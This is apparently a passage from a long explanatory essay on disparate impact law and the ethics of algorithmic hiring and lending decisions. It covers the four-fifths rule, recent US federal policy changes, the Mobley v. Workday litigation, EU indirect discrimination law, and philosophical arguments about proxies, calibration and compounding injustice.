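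The result also depends on the cutoff. In the town with two postcodes, the same scores gave a ratio of 0.25 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 1.00 with a cutoff of 0.4. A system can also pass the test while treating people differently because of race. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of the candidates in Gao and colleagues' test and favoured White names by about two percentage points, a ratio of roughly 0.98.

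Under the Guidelines, a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. Courts do not have to follow the rule. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the great majority of both Black and white police officers had passed a hair test for drugs. The ratio of their pass rates was far above four fifths, but a federal appeals court held that a statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of the disparate impact test. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish similar ratios for automated hiring tools, but it sets no minimum ratio.

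### When the label is the justification

An employer can defend a hiring test by showing that its scores predict something important about performance. The Guidelines call this criterion-related validity. For a written exam, the employer has to collect this evidence separately, for instance by comparing new employees' exam scores with their later work. For a predictive model, training already produces much of the evidence, because it finds whatever correlates with the label.

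Barocas and Selbst saw this as the doctrine's main weakness when applied to data mining. If predicting a job outcome is enough to justify a practice, Title VII would seem to permit a model that predicts one, even where its correlations come from past prejudice.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 60 in each group do good work. Supervisors give good ratings to 54 of the good workers in A but only 30 of those in B, and to nobody else. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would select Bs at 0.56 times the rate of As, so it would fail at the first step of the test. At the second step, the firm could report a perfect correlation with job ratings. Yet the model would reject 30 good workers in B and only six in A. To show this, the claimant would need another measure of performance, such as the number of customers' problems each person solved.

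The Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). A paper company defended its tests by comparing scores with supervisors' rankings of employees. The Court rejected the study partly because the supervisors had received instructions so vague that nobody could tell what they were ranking. The Guidelines later directed employers to examine every performance measure for factors that would unfairly alter a group's results.

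This gives a claimant a good argument against a model trained on supervisors' opinions. It helps less against the call centre, whose label is whether someone stayed a year. Under the Guidelines, an employer may use certain measures, including length of service, without a full study of the job if it shows why they matter in that workplace. The call centre could easily show that replacing staff is expensive. If Black employees left sooner because managers mistreated them, the label would be accurate and the model would predict it well, but the employer would be rejecting more Black applicants because of the effects of its own mistreatment. A court could refuse to accept that as a business necessity, but the correlation alone would not give it a reason to do so.

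### Alternatives that cost little

The last step matters more for models than for older hiring methods. An employer using a written exam may have no substitute ready, but a developer can retrain a model many times and sometimes find a version that is about as accurate with a smaller gap between groups, as Laufer and colleagues did.

It is unclear how hard a firm has to search for a less discriminatory alternative. Under Title VII, the claimant must show that the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative, and courts have seldom decided cases on this step. An employer that never looked for an alternative might argue that it has not refused one. A claimant usually needs the firm's records to find out whether a better model exists.

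### What the federal government has changed

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Banks and colleagues, it also required them to reconsider pending cases and court-supervised settlements that rely on the doctrine, and to explore whether federal law could override state protections.

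In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The department funds many police forces, so the change affects predictive policing. The Supreme Court had already barred private suits under such provisions in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to the agencies. The 2025 change ended that enforcement for organisations the department funds.

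The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June, deals with employment. The Office is the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law means. It concluded that the approach of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, is unconstitutional, and it narrowed all three steps:

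- The claimant must show, from the initial complaint onward, that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- The claimant must prove that the alternative works equally well, including in cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

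On this reading, a model that predicts its label better than guesswork would probably pass the second step, whatever was wrong with the label. The Office also considers the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful. Its objection to the burden has some merit, since one type of study requires 34 "essential" items of documentation. But the same rules include the instruction to examine performance measures for bias, and without it employers would have less reason to question a model's label.

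Even on the Office's strict terms, the third step could be riskier for a firm that uses a predictive model than for one that uses a written exam. The Office accepts that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks can support an inference of discrimination. Few alternatives to a written exam are free of drawbacks, but another version of a model may be equally accurate and cost almost nothing.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed recognition of disparate impact claims from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July. In a second opinion, on 12 June, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act creates no disparate impact liability. The Act's wording gives that view some support, because it has no equivalent to the phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which the Supreme Court relied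 on in the housing case. Defenders of the older reading cite congressional reports from the 1970s as evidence that Congress expected courts to apply *Griggs* to credit.

### What remains

None of this repeals a statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Title VII opinion does not amend the Act or end private or state-law claims. Courts may find the Office's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

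| Decision | Federal government's position | What a claimant can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Liability only where intent is likely | Title VII in private suits, and state law |
| Hiring, by age | Not covered by the June opinions | The federal age law, and state law |
| Mortgages and rented homes | General order to drop the doctrine | The Fair Housing Act |
| Personal loans and credit cards | No disparate impact liability | State law where it applies, and claims of disparate treatment |

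Oddly, a bank could face a federal disparate impact claim over its mortgage model but, if the Office is right, not over a similar model for personal loans.

Some state laws are more specific than the federal ones. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for such a group. A national employer therefore cannot safely ignore disparities just because federal agencies do. But *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, a June 2026 report by Bloomberg Government, describes how the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparities, since finding a racial gap also raises the question of what they may do about it.

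### The constitutional dispute

The administration's argument starts from the Supreme Court's rule that the Constitution forbids purposeful racial discrimination by government, not neutral laws that happen to affect races differently. The government also may not require or encourage private employers to discriminate in ways it may not itself. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact liability does this, because nearly every hiring requirement affects some group unequally. It says an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to track and adjust the racial makeup of its workforce.

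Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and the firefighters who would have been promoted sued. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The Court did not decide whether the doctrine itself was constitutional, but Justice Scalia wrote separately that it would have to face that question sooner or later.

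To avoid striking the statute down, the Office reads disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It reinterprets *Griggs* the same way. The lower courts in that case found no discriminatory intent, but Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its written test on the day the law took effect.

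The Office's interpretation is hard to defend from the statute's text alone, so it depends on the constitutional argument. The 1991 Act's stated purposes include codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court used those terms in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. *Griggs* said that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation. "Convenient" is a weaker standard than "necessity", and weaker even than the standard in *Wards Cove*, where the Court said that an insubstantial justification would not be enough.

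Banks and colleagues object that searching for intent makes little sense for AI. A lender's model can reproduce racial disparities through proxies even when neither its developer nor the lender intended them, so a doctrine limited to hidden intent would not cover such cases.

They also note that a model can use proxies and produce a disparity without any person considering race, but that a person who decides to reduce the disparity, for instance by choosing among models, does consider it. A strictly colour-blind rule could therefore permit the disparity and forbid efforts to reduce it. They regard the Supreme Court's move towards such a rule as a more lasting threat to the doctrine than the present administration is.

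The Office's position seems to extend that far, because it treats a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If an employer trained a hundred models and chose the one with the smallest racial gap, applicants whom another version would have invited could sue. But existing decisions give the employer a defence. In *Ricci* the Court said Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. In the housing case it said that mere awareness of race does not doom an effort that uses race-neutral means.

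The objection to New Haven's conduct was also partly that the candidates had already studied for the exam and earned their results, whereas nobody has earned a score from a model that the employer has yet to adopt. The administration's argument is therefore more convincing about discarding results than about designing a model, although the Supreme Court has not said where it would draw the line. A firm has a stronger legal position when its reason for a change is unrelated to race. A health programme would have such a reason for switching its model's label from cost to illness, because it is meant to treat illness.

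### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to large employers, in 2023. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, and reports applying since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software and being rejected for all of them. The company denies the claims. The main disagreements are about facts that no court has yet decided:

| Issue | What the applicants allege | What Workday answers |
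|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The software scores, sorts, ranks or screens out applicants | Employers decide, and can switch the AI features off |
| Training | One tool learns from current employees and from whom an employer disfavours | That tool only connects employers to other companies' AI |
| Effect | The software disadvantages Black, older and disabled applicants | It considers only qualifications, and testing confirms that it does not harm protected groups |

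In 2024 federal judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the disparate impact claims against Workday, which had argued that it was not the applicants' employer. Lin reasoned that a vendor can be liable if its customers delegate hiring functions to its tools, and that the complaint plausibly described software that took part in decisions instead of mechanically applying employers' criteria. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Lin settled a point of law without finding that Workday had discriminated.

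The next ruling concerned whether older applicants could sue together. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin answered that the applicants all share the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40. But Lin applied a standard close to mere plausibility, and the order's only effect was that people received notice and could join the case.

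One tool in the order, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in a job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Even if it compares only skills, the tool could have a disparate impact if, for example, older applicants describe the same skills in terms it recognises less well. The description does not show whether this happens, and neither does a long list of rejections, because most applicants for a popular job are rejected. The best evidence would be the labels the tool gave to comparable applicants above and below 40.

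On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants outside California who had sought jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. According to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Lin also kept a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

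The age claim faces a further problem because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page records. Employers also have an easier defence under this law than under Title VII, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by proposing an alternative. If Alex sued over age, the call centre could probably defend its use of distance by pointing to the cost of replacing staff.

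In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class, with a hearing set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A class can include people who never signed up, whereas members of the age group had to opt in. Dobler's *Workday will die KI-Sammelklage von Millionen Bewerbern stoppen* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November to prevent what could be millions of applicants from suing together. Plausible allegations are no longer enough for the plaintiffs, because the court examines the evidence more closely once the parties have exchanged it. If Lin rejects group treatment, each applicant would have to pay individually for an analysis of the software, which few could afford.

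Such cases are rare. Reuters suggests that many applicants do not know when an employer has used AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's claims, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) found that the agency had brought no lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI, even before the 2025 order.

### European law

European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. It applies when a neutral rule would put people of, say, one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths rule, and a claimant does not always need statistics.

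The largest difference is that an American claimant has to prove that a better alternative exists, whereas in Europe the employer or lender has to justify its rule. European law does not treat a rule as "necessary" if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. A European call centre would therefore have to explain why it needed to use distance from work, and a cheap alternative model with a smaller gap between groups would be evidence against it.

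The European Court of Justice has also dealt with proxies and opaque systems. In a 2015 case, a Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where it said tampering was common, and below two metres elsewhere. The Court held that even a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain, and that the practice could not be justified if the company had a less harmful way to prevent tampering. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that employees could not understand. The Court ruled that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. A rejected applicant could use the same reasoning against a scoring model that nobody outside the firm can inspect, but would first need figures showing that the model disadvantages a group.

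Those figures are often missing because European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. It requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to examine their training data for bias, and lets them process sensitive data for that purpose under strict conditions. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is unlawful, so courts will continue to decide that under the law of indirect discrimination.

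## Ethical argument: when a difference in outcome is a wrong

A rule can be lawful and still wrong someone. To compare the main views on when this happens, suppose Robin and Alex live in the town with two postcodes, where groups A and B are two races. Both are qualified for the same job. The model gives Robin, an A from the North, a score of 0.72 and Alex, a B from the South, a score of 0.48. The employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, so only Robin gets an interview. The model has no information about race, and their files differ only in postcode.

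These scores could come from the records of employers who preferred As, or from accurate records in which Bs left their jobs sooner. Whether the employer wrongs Alex may depend on which explanation is true and, if it is the second, on why Bs left sooner.

### Factual and moral disagreements

Alex's lower score looks like a real difference to someone who accepts the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", and like a fault in the records to someone who accepts the one they call "we're all equal".

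This can be a disagreement about facts. If past employers preferred As, a good test of performance at work could show whether qualified Bs do the job as well. But such evidence is often missing. For example, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that nobody can normally measure true reoffending rates, so an analyst has to make assumptions about them.

But "we're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim that decision-makers should treat the groups as equal even if they really differ, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same on both readings. However, a reliable test on which Bs did worse would refute only the factual claim.

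Their example is college admissions. One college wants students with high achievement when they apply, and another wants those with the most potential at birth. Staff at either college could disagree about whether exam marks measure the quality it wants, and better data might settle the disagreement. A third college wants to admit people from different social classes at about the same rate, which is a moral choice that no exam data could refute.

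A mistaken assumption about the records can harm either group. If the records understate one group's ability, trusting them harms that group. Friedler and colleagues show that if the groups really differ in ability for the task, equalising outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better. The records may also exaggerate a real difference.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

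Suppose the employer gives Southerners extra points, and a Northerner with slightly better marks loses an interview as a result. Researchers often describe this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the real conflict is between assumptions about why the groups differ.

For example, a college may conclude that hardship costs members of one group an average of 100 points on an entrance test. It can then treat a mark of 1,500 from that group as equal to 1,600 from the other. This is still individual fairness, because the college treats similar people similarly, but it has built the hardship into its measure of similarity. Each assumption has an individual version and a group version:

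| Why the groups differ | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare marks as recorded | Equal calibration |
| Unjust conditions | Compare marks adjusted for group | Equal selection rates |

An applicant from the better-off group who loses a place with 1,550 to someone with 1,500 is therefore really disputing the 100 points.

Binns is right that the two kinds of fairness need not rest on opposing principles. But the adjustment does not resolve every individual's complaint. The 100 points are an average, so a member of the disadvantaged group who attended an excellent school gets them, while someone from the other group who attended a terrible school does not.

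### Accurate predictions and unjust conditions

One view is that an accurate prediction wrongs nobody, and that society should correct inequality at its source. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) defends a narrower version that applies only to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them.

Hedden imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No better prediction is possible, and the algorithm takes no account of the room. Suppose Room A has 12 people with a 75 percent chance of heads and eight with a 12.5 percent chance, while Room B has ten with a 60 percent chance and ten with a 40 percent chance. If the results match the chances exactly, ten of the 20 coins in each room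 land heads, and the algorithm performs as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails all these tests of equality between groups even though the base rates are the same. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness, because this plainly fair algorithm can violate the other ten. Violating one of those ten may still be evidence of unfairness.

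If using a fair algorithm has unjust results, Hedden looks for the fault outside the algorithm. A congestion charge may be hard on poorer drivers, but a city could keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, the best response to unequal predictions may sometimes be criminal justice reform, reparations, or different cutoffs for different groups.

Critics reply that races differ from rooms because the rooms have no influence on the coins, whereas race affects where people live, what schools they attend and how police treat them. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a response to Hedden which holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label describes the coin itself, while a person's risk score is inferred from what other people did.

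Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic but argues that a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion proves that fairness does not require that criterion. The argument is logically sound, but it leaves open whether a criterion becomes important for groups with a history of injustice. Lazar and Stone hold a view of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

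Calibration has critics too. Hu argues that an imperfect score calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, cannot be calibrated for every group those people belong to, so it does not mean the same thing for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

If the records are accurate, applying Hedden's view could lower Alex's score. Qualified Southerners all score 0.48, but 80 percent of As and 40 percent of Bs among them stay a year. The score is therefore accurate for the group as a whole but too low for As and too high for Bs. With only these inputs, a model would have to use race to be calibrated for each race, and Alex's score would fall to 0.40. Hedden discusses this kind of conflict and would often seek more information. If none were available, Hedden would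 be inclined to give up blindness to group membership before calibration.

Advice to correct inequality at its source may also seem empty to Alex, who needs a job now and cannot wait for better housing policy. A defender of that advice can answer that one employer should not have to make up for society's failures. That answer fails if Bs left because the firm's own managers mistreated them, since the employer can fix that.

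### Treating people by race

A second view is that it is wrong to treat people differently because of a protected trait, even to help a disadvantaged group. On this view, giving Bs a lower cutoff repeats the old employers' mistake, this time in favor of Bs.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), which Gamal (2026) discusses in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review. Hawaii allowed only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 to vote for the trustees of an agency that managed resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. Harold Rice, a white descendant of missionaries and ranchers, sued. The Court held that Hawaii was using ancestry as a proxy for race, and that an inquiry into race "demeans the dignity and worth of a person".

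Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the same kind of rule can serve opposite purposes. Oklahoma once exempted people from a literacy test if their ancestors had been entitled to vote before the Constitution protected Black voters. That rule used ancestry to exclude Black people, while Hawaii's used it to give a once sovereign people some control over their resources. A defender of the Court could reply that officials are poor judges of their own good intentions, and that Hawaii's rule kept Rice from voting, whatever its purpose. These are reasons to examine such rules closely, but they do not show that a rule meant to repair a wrong is morally the same as one meant to exclude.

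People who hold this view do not have to accept Alex's rejection. If the postcode matters only because past employers preferred As, the model repeats the treatment these people condemn. Deleting the postcode would give every qualified applicant a score of 0.60 without using anyone's race. The case is harder if the records are accurate, because the postcode then helps predict who will stay, but only by revealing race. Whether they should accept the rejection then depends on what counts as a racial proxy.

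### How the meaning of race changes what counts as a proxy

Gamal argues that no formal property makes an input a racial proxy. Every definition relies on some view of what race is, and judges usually present theirs as obvious. In *Williams v. Dart*, a Chicago-area sheriff kept people in jail after judges granted them bail, and about four in five of them were Black. A federal appeals court accepted that neighbourhood and arrest history could be proxies for race, but said nobody had explained how pending charges could be. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, a company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut off her locks. The court held that the law protects traits people cannot change, which might include hair texture but not hairstyle.

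These approaches disagree about the town's postcode:

| What makes an input a racial proxy | Example | Is the postcode one? |
|---|---|---|
| It matches race exactly | Justice Thomas's view that a law for freed slaves was race-neutral, because not all Black Americans had been enslaved | No, since a fifth of each group lives in the other postcode |
| It overlaps closely with race | *Williams v. Dart* | Probably |
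| People cannot change it | *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* | No, since people can move |
| It helps to make up race itself | Scholars who see race as a social creation | It is part of race, and "proxy" is the wrong word |

People who hold the last view think that laws and institutions created racial categories, partly based on where people lived. Gamal cites late nineteenth-century instructions for American census takers to record people of mixed Native American and white descent as white if they lived among white people and as Indian if they lived among Indians. On this view, someone who says that Robin and Alex differ "only by postcode" may already be describing a racial difference.

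This matters for a repair that some economists propose. They include race when they fit a model, so that other inputs do not absorb its effect, and then calculate everyone's score using the same average value for race. In the town, the model would give postcode no weight, and every qualified applicant would score 0.60. Gamal objects that the method assumes race can be separated from its supposed proxies. The arithmetic works for race as a column in the records, but the disagreement is about whether that column captures everything that race involves.

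According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Weinberger defends the ordinary causal approach by focusing on signals of race instead of race itself, as paired-application tests do with names. This works less well for a postcode, which signals race but also affects things such as commute length.

The choice of definition has practical effects. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to remove advertising categories "semantically or conceptually related" to protected groups, and to adopt a system for narrowing demographic gaps in who saw housing advertisements. Gamal objects that the definition targets the names of categories, while Meta can still use people's data to sort them into groups that see different advertisements. This is a good point, because a group can keep the same members under a new name. Gamal also regards the sorting itself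 as a new form of racialisation, since it treats people as inherently different and gives them unequal opportunities. That is less convincing for a category such as people interested in cooking, because few would regard that interest as an inherent difference.

### Compounding injustice

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2021) that compounding a prior injustice always counts as a reason against an action. This gives a reason to object to some accurate predictions. Suppose employers underpay a woman because of her sex, and a bank then refuses her a loan because her income is low. The bank is right about her income, but its refusal adds a new loss to an old injustice. Past injustice can also make data inaccurate, and then better data helps. But as Hellman points out in the abstract of the published version (2023), better data does not solve the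 problem when the injustice has produced real differences in wealth, health or skill.

On this view, Alex has a complaint if past employers preferred As, or if the records are accurate but Bs left because managers mistreated them. If Bs left because other firms offered them better jobs, there may be no injustice to compound. Applying the principle therefore requires evidence about why the outcomes differed, which the records may not contain.

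It may seem unfair to hold an innocent employer responsible for what others did. Binns notes that people disagree, often politically, about how far decision-makers are responsible for compounding or correcting inequality. A 2020 draft of Hellman's article distinguishes a duty to compensate victims of injustice from a limit on how people may interact with them. The principle seems to be a limit of this kind. It does not require the bank to make up the woman's lost pay, but it gives the bank a reason not to use her low pay against her. A high enough risk of default could outweigh that reason.

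A more difficult case is a qualified A who lives in the South and has the same file and score (0.48) as Alex, but has suffered no injustice as an A. Under the principle, the employer has a reason to interview Alex that does not apply to this applicant. To act on it directly, the employer would have to ask about race, which people who object to all racial classification would condemn. Ignoring the postcode for everyone would avoid that conflict and help both applicants, but it would make the prediction slightly less accurate if the records are true.

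### Being judged as an individual

Alex could also complain that the employer based the decision on what other Southerners did. Binns traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that general rules could not deal correctly with some human affairs. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls it "particularised justice".

Taken strictly, the complaint applies to every statistical model. Robin's interview also depended on what other people did, in this case qualified Northerners. Binns points out that even a model that satisfies individual fairness gives the same result to everyone with the same inputs, so it still treats people as members of a group, though a smaller one. Binns suggests that anyone who wants individual judgement should reconsider using machine learning for such decisions.

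Benjamin Eidelson, another legal philosopher, defends a claim that is easier to satisfy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a decision-maker may use statistics about groups, even about race or sex, but must also pay attention to how people's own choices distinguish them from the group. If Alex stayed six years in a previous job, an employer worried about turnover should take that into account. The town's model cannot, because its only inputs are qualification and postcode. Adding employment history would take little effort, but it would not help someone applying for a first job.

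Reliable people from poor neighbourhoods have difficulty showing that they are reliable, because they share so many recorded features with people who are not. Grant calls this difficulty "evidentiary unfairness". Alex, who lives in a poor neighbourhood, has to find some way to prove the reliability that Robin is assumed to have because of an address.

Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen are more sceptical of individual judgement. They argue that equality sometimes requires ignoring differences between people. Airport staff scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people would find it less fair to search only those with a high risk score. By the same reasoning, an employer could ignore postcodes even if they were slightly informative.

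Human judgement of individual cases does not guarantee fairness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a study by Albright of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones.

### One rule operating everywhere

Some rejections have no good reason behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a bank whose records happen to contain several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted. A model trained on those records might learn to reject people named Jamila, including those who would repay.

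Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that if the pattern is pure coincidence, one bank that follows it does not wrong Jamila. They call a rule arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. The bank loses a good customer, but it has no duty to applicants to run its business efficiently. The moral problem arises when every bank follows the same rule, because Jamila then cannot borrow from anyone.

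Suppose ten employers each have a 50 percent chance of rejecting Alex. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject Alex is about one in a thousand. If they all use the same model, it is one in two. Alex would get five interviews on average in both cases, but with a shared model Alex gets either ten or none. Employers that buy models from different companies may still reject the same people if those companies train their models on the same data.

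Anyone who holds this position has to explain how individually harmless rejections can add up to a wrong, and who commits it. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. They accept that a rational rule could also do too much harm for a firm's interests alone to justify it. The wrong therefore lies mainly in the extent of the exclusion. It is then natural to hold the supplier of a widely used model or a regulator responsible, since an individual employer may not know which models other employers use.

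Their remedy is to keep several models of similar accuracy and choose one at random for each decision, which spreads the mistakes among different people. This would help someone like Jamila if only some of the models had learned to reject the name. It would help Alex much less, because Alex's low score comes from the town's records and not from chance.

Whether the postcode rule is arbitrary depends on what the records reflect. If they reflect an old preference for As, the rule does not help an employer find capable people, and applying it across the town would exclude Southerners for no good reason. If Bs do leave sooner, the rule serves each employer's interests, but qualified Southerners could still be unable to get an interview anywhere in town. Creel and Hellman would ask whether lower staff turnover justifies that.
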